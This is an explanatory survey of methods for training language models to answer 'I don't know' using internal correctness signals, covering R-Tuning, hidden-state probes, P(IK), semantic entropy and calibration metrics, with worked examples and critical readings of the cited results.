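# Training language models to say "I don't know" from their own internal signals of correctness

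## Abstention training and the signals inside a model

Abstention training teaches a large language model to decline a question, typically by writing "I don't know", when the answer it would otherwise give is probably wrong. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It writes fluently even when its training text didn't contain the relevant fact, and researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations. For each practice question, the trainer has to decide whether the model should have answered. The usual method is to compare the model's answer with an answer key, or to have a person or another model judge it. Either kind of verdict is an external label. Newer methods instead use an internal correctness signal, which is any quantity computed from the model itself that predicts whether its answer is right.

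### Why training favours a guess

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning. The trainer supplies questions with the desired replies, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to make each token of those replies more probable. Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of hardware, so groups with little of it often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

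Training on preferences often follows. Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and the chosen and rejected replies form a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a single score, higher for the kind of reply annotators chose. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

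Errors start in pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Their analysis predicts that if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

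Post-training should correct this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* points from answering and zero from abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed gave no credit for abstaining, and on the tenth, WildBench, an abstention could still score below a fair reply that contained a hallucination. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. A threshold of 0.9 implies a penalty of 9 points, and one of 0.75 a penalty of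 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). How much of any particular model's hallucination comes from these incentives has to be determined empirically.

Preference training has the same effect, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because annotators often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the reward model reproduces that bias. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Kalai and colleagues counter that a system would never hallucinate if it used a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use, so every abstention method has to find a tolerable balance between declining most questions and guessing.

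### R-Tuning

The standard method comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning directly teaches a model to guess, because it trains the model to give the answer in the key to every question, even when the model didn't learn that answer in pretraining. They instead run the model once over the training questions and compare its answers with the key. They put the questions it answers correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set, then rewrite the target answers and fine-tune the model on them.

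R-Tuning rewrites the training data in one of two ways. The main version keeps the correct answer both for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong. It then adds the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer to every question the model got wrong with an expression of ignorance. Later comparisons often use this simpler relabelling but call it R-Tuning.

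R-Tuning-R makes the remaining answers more reliable. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, a LLaMA-7B fine-tuned with this method answered 44% of the test questions from familiar domains and got 86% of those right, while a conventionally fine-tuned copy answered everything and got 64% right. The R-Tuning-R model thus answered only about 38% of all the questions correctly, though it also gave far fewer wrong answers than the conventional copy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the same model answered under 10% of the questions and got 46% of those right, or about 4% of the exam. The conventional copy scored 33%, though much of that is luck, since random guessing among four options yields 25%. Accuracy on answered questions alone does not measure over-refusal, which is abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly.

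### Taking the decision from the model

The relabelling step only needs a judgment of whether the model answers each question correctly, and this judgment does not have to come from an answer key. Researchers have tried three substitutes. Token probabilities require the least extra computation, since the network already produces them. Other things equal, an answer is more likely to be correct if each of its tokens had a high probability. The second substitute is agreement among samples, which requires asking the model the same question several times and measuring how similar the answers are. The third is the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on these vectors, can estimate whether an answer is correct or will be correct once the model generates it.

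A question in the R-Tuning paper about where Blaine Willenborg was born shows how the decision can differ. The correct answer in the key is Miami, but the paper's conventionally fine-tuned model answered New York. Suppose the model about to undergo abstention training also answers New York. A trainer with the key sees the mismatch and changes the target to "I don't know".

A trainer without an answer key can sample several answers, say ten, at a temperature (a setting for randomness) high enough to let them vary. Suppose four are New York, three Chicago, two Miami and one Dallas. The entropy of these answers, −Σ *f* ln *f*, where *f* is the share of each distinct answer, is about 1.28. It would be zero if all ten agreed. If 1.28 is above the trainer's cutoff, the target again becomes "I don't know". A trainer using hidden states would instead feed in the question, record the vector at its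 last token and apply the probe, and can do this before the model writes an answer.

The recipes give different results in other cases. If all ten samples had said New York, the entropy would be zero, and the trainer without a key would keep New York as the target. Fine-tuning would then reinforce a false answer that a trainer with the key would have caught. If the single attempt in the key-based recipe had happened to be Miami, the trainer would have classified the question as known, although eight of the ten samples gave other answers.

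Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the sampling recipe, R-Tuning-U, which draws ten answers per question and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. It still needs the answer key, because the training target includes the correct answer; only the words "sure" and "unsure" depend on the samples. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement over meanings instead of exact wordings, and for low-entropy questions it uses the model's own answer as the target rather than the answer key's.

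### Knowing and saying

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) sort a model's outputs into four states, based on whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether the output honestly reflects that.

| | Output reflects the model's knowledge | Output does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | It gives the correct answer | It gives a wrong answer anyway |
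| Model lacks the knowledge | It admits that it does not know | It invents an answer |

Liang and colleagues count both entries in the right-hand column as hallucination. A model can get something wrong even when it knows the answer, because of how it generates text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that a model can't go back and change a token once it has generated it. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is plausible because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it makes the sentence hard to finish truthfully. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Random sampling can also pick an unlikely word that leads to a wrong answer.

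Abstention training needs to distinguish invented answers from errors on questions the model knows. An invented answer should become "I don't know", while a question the model knows but fumbles should get its correct answer. Relabelling that question as unknown teaches the model to over-refuse. Marking a single answer against a key cannot separate the two cases. Liang and colleagues therefore judge knowledge from several answers, reasoning that a stored fact tends to recur across samples while inventions vary. They call a question known if all the sampled answers count as correct, unknown if none do, and mixed otherwise. Mixed questions made up only 8 to 10% of their data, but the automatic scorer set the line between correct and incorrect at the median score, so that share is weak evidence of how often models fumble what they know. They then used these categories to rank answers for reinforcement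 learning, a method they call RLKF.

### Measuring a signal

The success of these methods depends on how well the signal tracks correctness, which researchers measure in two ways. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the signal scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a signal is well calibrated, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were correct, and average the gaps.

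A signal can be well calibrated but bad at ranking right answers above wrong ones, or the reverse. If a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence for every answer, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. A signal that gives 0.51 to every right answer and 0.50 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. For abstention, poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking, because a trainer can move the cutoff.

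### The claim that models know what they know

The idea that a model contains usable information about its own correctness owes much to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model answered a question, then was shown its answer and judged whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability it gave to "true". Without worked examples, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Putting twenty examples in the prompt improved calibration, and on short-answer tasks, also showing the model several of its other sampled answers improved its judgements overall.

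P(True) is a judgement about a proposed answer. To get at the model's own state of knowledge, the team trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question, marked them against a key, and used the share that were right as the training target. With the 52-billion-parameter model they obtained these AUROC values:

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on every task except GSM8K |
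|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (story completion) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of the skill carried over from trivia to unfamiliar tasks, but calibration on those tasks was often poor. P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article containing the answer before a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78%.

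It is less clear that P(IK) measures self-knowledge, because a predictor could score well by learning which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, pretrained on different data, using only questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore reflects some knowledge specific to each model, but not much. Predicting A's correctness worked equally well whether training started from A's weights or B's (AUROC 0.863 for both), although B's correctness was easier to predict when starting from B's weights. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on answers marked against an answer key, so P(IK)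 reflects what a model can learn about its competence as well as what it already encoded.

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's hidden states, without changing the model's weights. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, recorded the hidden states as a model read each one, and always tested the network on a topic left out of its training. Average accuracy was 71% to 83% depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing. The 71% is for OPT-6.7b at the best of the five layers they tried, where accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. They also found that a sentence's raw probability is a weak guide to its truth, because it depends heavily on sentence length and word frequency.

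Later results cast some doubt on the word "knows" in that paper's title. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports a later finding that the classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, had learned a feature that correlated with truth in its training data but not beyond it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested common probing methods on 16 open models and found no reliable direction for truth that transferred between settings. In some settings, the probes did worse than asking the model directly.

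## Reading correctness from hidden states

A correctness probe fitted to a model's hidden states can replace the answer key in abstention training only if it estimates well enough whether the model is right. Running the probe adds very little to the computation the model already does.

### How to build a probe

The trainer runs the model on a set of questions and labels each one known if the model answers correctly and unknown otherwise. For each question, the trainer also saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, usually the last token. Each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last state can reflect the whole question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probes Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each.

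The classifier is usually a logistic regression:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in the state by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total, *w*·*h* + *b*, into a probability *p*. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. To fit *w* and *b*, an optimiser minimises the average of a loss, which is −ln *p* when the model was right and −ln(1 − *p*) when it was wrong. For a wrong answer, the loss is 2.3 if *p* is 0.9 and 0.92 if *p* is 0.6. Because confident mistakes add so much to the loss, the fitted probabilities tend to be close to the real frequencies.

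A linear classifier can only measure how far a state lies along one direction, so if it succeeds, the information must be fairly easy to extract. A large network, by contrast, could work out the answer from whatever the state contains. Simple probes also work better on small datasets. With 600 training examples, Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised the calibration error on factual questions from 0.104 to at least 0.33. Even a linear probe has thousands of weights to fit, so Kale first compresses each state to 128 numbers, keeping the directions along which states vary most.

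Finally, the trainer tests the probe on new questions. Trainers commonly fit a separate probe at every layer and choose between them on a third set of questions, because choosing on the test set would inflate the result. All the material derived from one question also has to stay in the same set. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that earlier results on the same model were too high partly because rows built from a single source item were in both the training and the test data.

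### An early result above 85%

Liang and colleagues used this method on chat models from 2023: Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Qwen (7 and 14 billion) and Ziya-reader (13 billion). They had GPT-3.5 write questions and reference answers from Chinese and English Wikipedia passages, and each model answered each question five times. They scored every answer on its similarity to the reference and to the model's other answers. Answers scoring above the 65th percentile counted as correct, and those below the 35th as incorrect. A question counted as known only if all five answers were correct, and as unknown only if all five were incorrect.

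A linear probe on the question's last token predicted these labels with over 85% accuracy at its best layer in most setups. Accuracy rose quickly through the early and middle layers and then stayed high. This was good evidence that a model's state before answering differs between questions it handles well and those it handles badly.

But the cut-offs made the task easier than it would be in real use. The middle 30% of answers received no label, and a question was kept only if its five answers were all labelled correct or all labelled incorrect. The probe therefore only had to separate these two groups. A deployed model also has to handle the questions in between, where abstention is hardest to get right.

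Percentile cut-offs also fix in advance the share of answers labelled correct, so the top 35% count as correct whether the model got 20% or 80% right. Because agreement among the model's own answers contributes to the score, the probe partly learns to predict how much those answers will agree. Liang and colleagues later used the probe as one component of DreamCatcher, their automatic tool for labelling hallucinations.

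### Before and after the answer

A probe on the last token of the question runs before the model has written anything, which is when the model must either answer or abstain. But the hidden state at that token is the same whichever answer the model then samples, so the probe can't score individual answers. If a model gets a question right six times in ten, the best possible pre-answer probe outputs 0.6 every time.

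A post-answer probe reads a hidden state that reflects both the question and the answer, so it can separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *LUMOS* (2026), a typical example, pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own outputs where possible. It records the hidden state at the last token of the combined question and answer, fits a logistic regression at each layer, and keeps the layer with the best AUROC on a development set. The correct answer doesn't have to come from the model, so this probe judges proposed answers, much as P(True) does.

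When a model reasons at length, it is harder to tell where its answer begins. Kirin originally cut the text at the line marked as the final answer and treated everything earlier as pre-answer. An audit of 1,557 answers to logic puzzles later found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning before that line. In those cases, the probe could have been checking a finished answer.

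Kale compared pre-answer and post-answer probes in five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. Before the model answered, one prompt asked for its chance of success. After it answered, another asked how likely the answer was to be right. Kale fitted probes to the hidden state at the end of each prompt, at every eighth layer. Post-answer probes were better calibrated at most layers, and calibration was usually best around layers 16 to 24. For Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, the post-answer calibration error was 0.14 at layer 8, 0.09 at layer 16 and 0.18 at layer 32.

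Layer 32 is the last layer of that model, and Kale takes the decline there as a sign that the model encodes confidence before it selects an output. This interpretation is less well supported for Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, because it has 64 layers and the published results stop at layer 32.

Reading the state after the answer costs more than twice as much, since the model has to write the answer first. Kale's remedy is to use the post-answer probe as a teacher. The teacher learns from correctness labels and gives each training example a probability *t*. A second linear predictor, which sees only the pre-answer state, then learns to output a value *ĉ* that minimises the sum of (*ĉ* − *t*)². The average AUROC values were:

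| Questions | Ordinary pre-answer probe | Distilled pre-answer predictor | Post-answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematical | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, distillation closes between 53% and 72% of the gap. The paper's figures are 32% to 66%, perhaps because it averaged them differently. The distilled predictor and the ordinary pre-answer probe use the same hidden states, so the gain cannot come from extra information about the question. More likely, the predictor learns more from each example when the target is a value like 0.7 or 0.95 instead of 1 or 0.

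Kale also reports that the distilled predictor beats an ordinary pre-answer probe when both have 25 examples. However, the teacher had learned from the full training set, so the method still depends on many more than 25 labels. Distilled predictors transferred to other datasets in the same domain, but showed no consistent advantage across domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics. A trainer labelling a mixed set of questions would probably need labelled examples from each domain.

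### Probes compared with stated confidence

Teaching a model to express its internal signal is of little use if its words already convey the same information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with stated confidence in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers trained with reinforcement learning to predict events. One question was where a court would hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge. The model usually gets five news articles, reasons about them, and gives an answer with a probability. Another language model then checks the answer against what happened.

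Their main probe reads layer 21 late in the reasoning. It summarises the states of all the tokens so far, using a measure of how their features vary together, and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. They also ran simpler probes on two GLM models, which they had not trained for forecasting:

| Model | Probe calibration error | Stated calibration error | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
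| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The forecaster was overconfident at the top of its range. Answers it rated 93% likely to be right were right 70% of the time, and those it rated 75% likely were right 44% of the time. The probe's probabilities were much closer to the actual accuracy, but its AUROC was almost identical to the forecaster's. The probe therefore added little for abstention in this model, because a trainer could move the cutoff on the stated probability and separate right answers from wrong ones about as well.

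The calibration comparison also favors the probe, which was trained on answers marked for correctness, while the stated probability was not adjusted using such answers. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of a Qwen3-8B model trained to report it, which reduced its calibration error to 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

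The GLM results are more favourable to probes, though some of the reasoning that the probes read already contained a draft answer or a probability. After the team removed those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC held up at 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air but fell from 0.099 to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which is not clearly above zero. Kale also found that the best probe beat stated confidence, by 0.05 to 0.15 in AUROC depending on the domain and on whether the model had answered yet. So hidden states often contain ranking information that stated confidence lacks, but how much varies a lot between models.

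*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with the token probability they assigned to their chosen option, which can be measured without a probe. The researchers gave 30 open models eight classification tasks and asked for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. When they averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.26 for base models, which have only had pretraining, and −0.005 for instruction-tuned models, which have also been trained to follow requests.

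The near-zero figure describes averages, but abstention depends on individual questions. Across individual questions, the mean correlation was 0.118 for base models and 0.172 for instruction-tuned ones. Both are weak, and the difference is not statistically reliable. The paper attributes the weak correlations to scores bunching together. If a model gives almost every answer a 9 or a 10, its scores cannot reflect differences between questions, whatever its probabilities are. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the scores and weakened their correlation with the probabilities. These results do not show that the probabilities are right, since they can be badly calibrated too.

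### From decodable to known

A probe, like P(IK), can succeed just by detecting that a question is hard or belongs to a topic the model is bad at, so its success doesn't prove that the model has an internal signal of whether its answer is right. The forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when its news articles contained the answer, and 26% to 33% when they did not. Probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, but they may have done so partly by detecting whether the articles contained a likely answer. This would be useful for deciding when to abstain, but someone reading the prompt could notice the same thing without access to the model.

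The obvious control is to test how well a classifier predicts correctness from the question's text alone. Kazei did this with 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Many benchmarks combine easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends, so a probe can do well by detecting a recent year. Kazei added obscure older questions, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor, which the model often gets wrong even though the answer was probably in its training data.

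For Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe beat the best text-based classifier by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. For Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin was only about 6 points on the one set where Kazei tested it. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly, and found no equivalent in the Qwen report. That training might have strengthened the signal, but comparing finished models cannot show whether it did. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found that in many existing benchmarks, the question itself helps predict whether the model will answer correctly. After controlling for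 this, it found that the model's internal state contributed substantially less than earlier work had reported.

A stricter control compares answers to the same question. Kirin sampled several answers to each logic puzzle from Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. A probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Token confidence had an AUROC of 0.515. On a second set of 1,164 questions, however, token confidence combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did.

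When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The sample is small and covers only one type of puzzle, but question difficulty cannot explain the result. The visible text might explain it, because a separate language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

Even a signal that goes beyond the question's text may not be specific to the model. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) used probes to predict how accurate a model would be on different kinds of visual question. When the kinds differed in image conditions, a probe on GLM-4.6V-Flash's own hidden states reached a partial correlation of 0.44. Probes on two other models' hidden states reached 0.35 and 0.33 when predicting GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy, and the difference was too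 small to distinguish from chance. Kadavath and colleagues had found a modest model-specific component when comparing two language models, so whether the signal is specific to the model may depend on the task.

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels measured, whether that was similarity to a GPT-3.5 reference, another model's verdict or an exact match with an answer key. If an exact-match grader rejects valid paraphrases, the probe will learn to give low scores to questions where the model tends to paraphrase. A trainer who uses a probe fitted to an answer key therefore still relies on external labels, but a probe fitted on a few thousand of them can score any number of unlabelled questions. Semantic entropy probes need no answer key because they learn to predict how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, but a model's answers can agree and still be wrong.

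Information can also be present without affecting what the model writes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The second was more accurate, often above 90%, and the two disagreed on some questions. When they disagree, the correct option can be readable from the state even though the model picks another. This fits the idea that models sometimes answer incorrectly despite having the relevant knowledge, but it also means that a probe's success doesn't show what determines the model's answer.

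Testing whether a model uses a direction requires changing its hidden state. Kazei did this by adding vectors to the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B just before it began to answer. A vector along the direction that separated refusals from wrong answers, scaled to 0.9 times the state's typical length, raised the share of previously wrong answers that opened with refusal wording from 10% to 97%. Only 30% became actual refusals, because the model often opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff" and then answered anyway. A vector along the correctness direction changed only a handful of borderline answers, with similar results whether it pointed forwards or backwards. Kirin also tried to improve Ouro's answers by steering along directions taken from probes, without success. Other methods might work, but these failures show that a direction that predicts correctness well doesn't necessarily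 influence the output.

All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals in Kazei's test were on questions about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The date seems to have triggered the refusals, since the model never declined an obscure older question, even though it got two thirds of them wrong. Abstention training would have to connect "I don't know" to the correctness signal instead, and showing that it has done so requires causal tests on the trained model.

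## Agreement among sampled answers as a training label

A trainer who has neither an answer key nor access to hidden states can use agreement among repeated answers as the training label. Generating ten answers to a question takes much more computation than running a probe, but abstention training requires this only for the training questions, since the trained model answers or abstains in a single attempt.

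The simplest measure of agreement is sampling consistency, often called self-consistency, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven of ten samples agree, it is 0.7, whatever the other three are. Entropy also depends on how those three are divided among different answers. Both measures need a rule for when two answers count as the same.

### Grouping answers by meaning

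String entropy counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly. This is tolerable when the model replies in one or two words, but with full sentences, "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" become two different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed sorting the samples into groups with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups:

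SE = −Σ *p*(*C*) ln *p*(*C*)

Here *C* is a group and *p*(*C*) is the probability that the model gives an answer in it. The original version estimates *p*(*C*) by adding up the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in the group. A simpler version, called discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in the group, so it works even when a developer hides the token probabilities.

Kuhn and colleagues use two-way entailment to decide whether two answers mean the same. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "He met a pie-man and a horse" entails "He met a pie-man", but not the reverse, so they go in different groups. A second language model judges entailment from both answers and the question. The question is included because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own, but as a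 reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". The algorithm takes the samples one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

Suppose a model answers a question about a singer's birthplace with ten differently worded sentences. Seven say Lisbon, two say Porto and one says Madrid. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If all ten sentences had said Lisbon, they would form a single group, and the semantic entropy would be 0. String entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, in both cases, because no two sentences match. It therefore cannot distinguish a model that gives different answers from one that gives the same answer in different words.

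The result depends on how well the second model judges meaning. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 judgements by hand and found 92.7% accuracy on the trivia set TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared whole groupings with those of a human annotator, and entailment-based grouping scored between 0.61 and 0.89 out of 1, depending on the measure of agreement and the judge. Some mistakes come from the grouping rule itself. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The year doesn't entail the day, so the entropy was high although the samples did not conflict. Training on this label would teach the model to abstain on a question it can answer.

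That example comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which tested the measure as an error detector on six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The five question sets covered subjects including trivia, biomedicine and school mathematics, and each question was sampled ten times. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the probabilities of exact token sequences, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state. The probe was trained on answers marked against a key and did worse still on questions unlike its training set, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training.

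### Fine-tuning on semantic entropy

Tjandra and colleagues used this detector's output as a training label. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model by Meta, on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions), NQ (real Google queries) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, asked without the passages). They took 2,000 questions for training and 500 for validation from each dataset. The model had to answer in a full sentence in one version of the experiment and in a few words in the other.

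For every training question, the model gave one standard answer at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1. If the semantic entropy of those ten was above a threshold, the training target was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, the target was the standard answer, right or wrong. The team then fine-tuned the model on these targets using LoRA.

They tried nine thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25. With ten samples, a nine-to-one split gives an entropy of 0.33, so at the lowest threshold, one answer that differs in meaning from the other nine turns the target into an abstention. At the highest, all ten answers have to differ in meaning. They trained a model at each threshold, picked the one that did best on the validation questions, and repeated the training at that threshold with three random seeds. Picking the threshold requires marking the validation answers against a key, so the full method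 depends on external judgement even though the training labels don't.

Tjandra and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, which uses the answer key, and R-Tuning-U, which uses string entropy and for which they ran the same search over thresholds. To judge entailment when computing semantic entropy, they tried both DeBERTa, a small model trained for that task, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family as the one they were training.

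### The accuracy-engagement distance

Accuracy on answered questions rewards a model for answering almost nothing, so Tjandra and colleagues devised a measure that also counts lost answers. If a model faces *D* questions and gives *C* right answers and *I* wrong ones, its accuracy-engagement distance (AED) is

AED = √[(*I*² + (*D* − *C*)²) / (2*D*²)]

This is the distance from a perfect model, which has *C* = *D* and *I* = 0, scaled so that 0 is best and 1 means every answer is wrong. (The paper's text reverses the two ends, but the formula and results are unambiguous.) A model that answers all of 2,500 questions and gets 70% right scores 0.30. A model that answers only ten and gets seven right scores 0.71, although its accuracy on answered questions is the same.

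For a model that never abstains, the AED is its error rate, and for one that always abstains it is 1/√2, or 0.707. The measure penalizes abstention fairly heavily. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 400 wrong has an AED of 0.40. If training makes it abstain on 200 of the questions it got wrong and 100 of those it got right, its errors halve and its accuracy on answered questions rises from 60% to 71%, but its AED falls only to 0.38. A hospital might consider that a large improvement even if a trivia app might not, but the AED weighs wrong answers against lost right ones in the same way for both.

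These are the average distances, and lower is better. "Familiar" means the test questions came from the same set as the training questions, and "new" means they came from another set.

| Answers and test questions | Semantic entropy, Llama judge | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa judge | R-Tuning (answer key) | R-Tuning-U (string entropy) | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, familiar | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
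| Short answers, familiar | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Sentences, new | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, new | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

Tjandra and colleagues claim to reduce hallucination rates by up to 30.1% for sentence-length answers. This figure is the relative drop in AED, which is not a hallucination rate, from 0.521 to 0.364 in the first row of the table. The comparison is with string entropy, the weakest method in the table. The model scored 0.380 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on semantic entropy lowered its AED by about 4%.

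String entropy does badly here because, as in the worked example, full sentences rarely match word for word. Nearly every question therefore looks uncertain, and nearly every target becomes an abstention. On BioASQ, the model trained this way scored 0.654, close to the 0.707 of a model that never answers, while the original model scored 0.354. With short answers, where wording varies less, string entropy comes within 0.012 of the best semantic-entropy method.

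The comparison with R-Tuning matters more, because R-Tuning uses the correct answers to label its training data. Semantic entropy with the Llama judge beat it in all four rows. Part of the lead on familiar questions may come from how the thresholds were chosen. The entropy methods' thresholds were picked from nine candidates using the same 500 questions that supply the reported score, while R-Tuning had no threshold to adjust. But this can't explain the lead on new questions, which is about as large.

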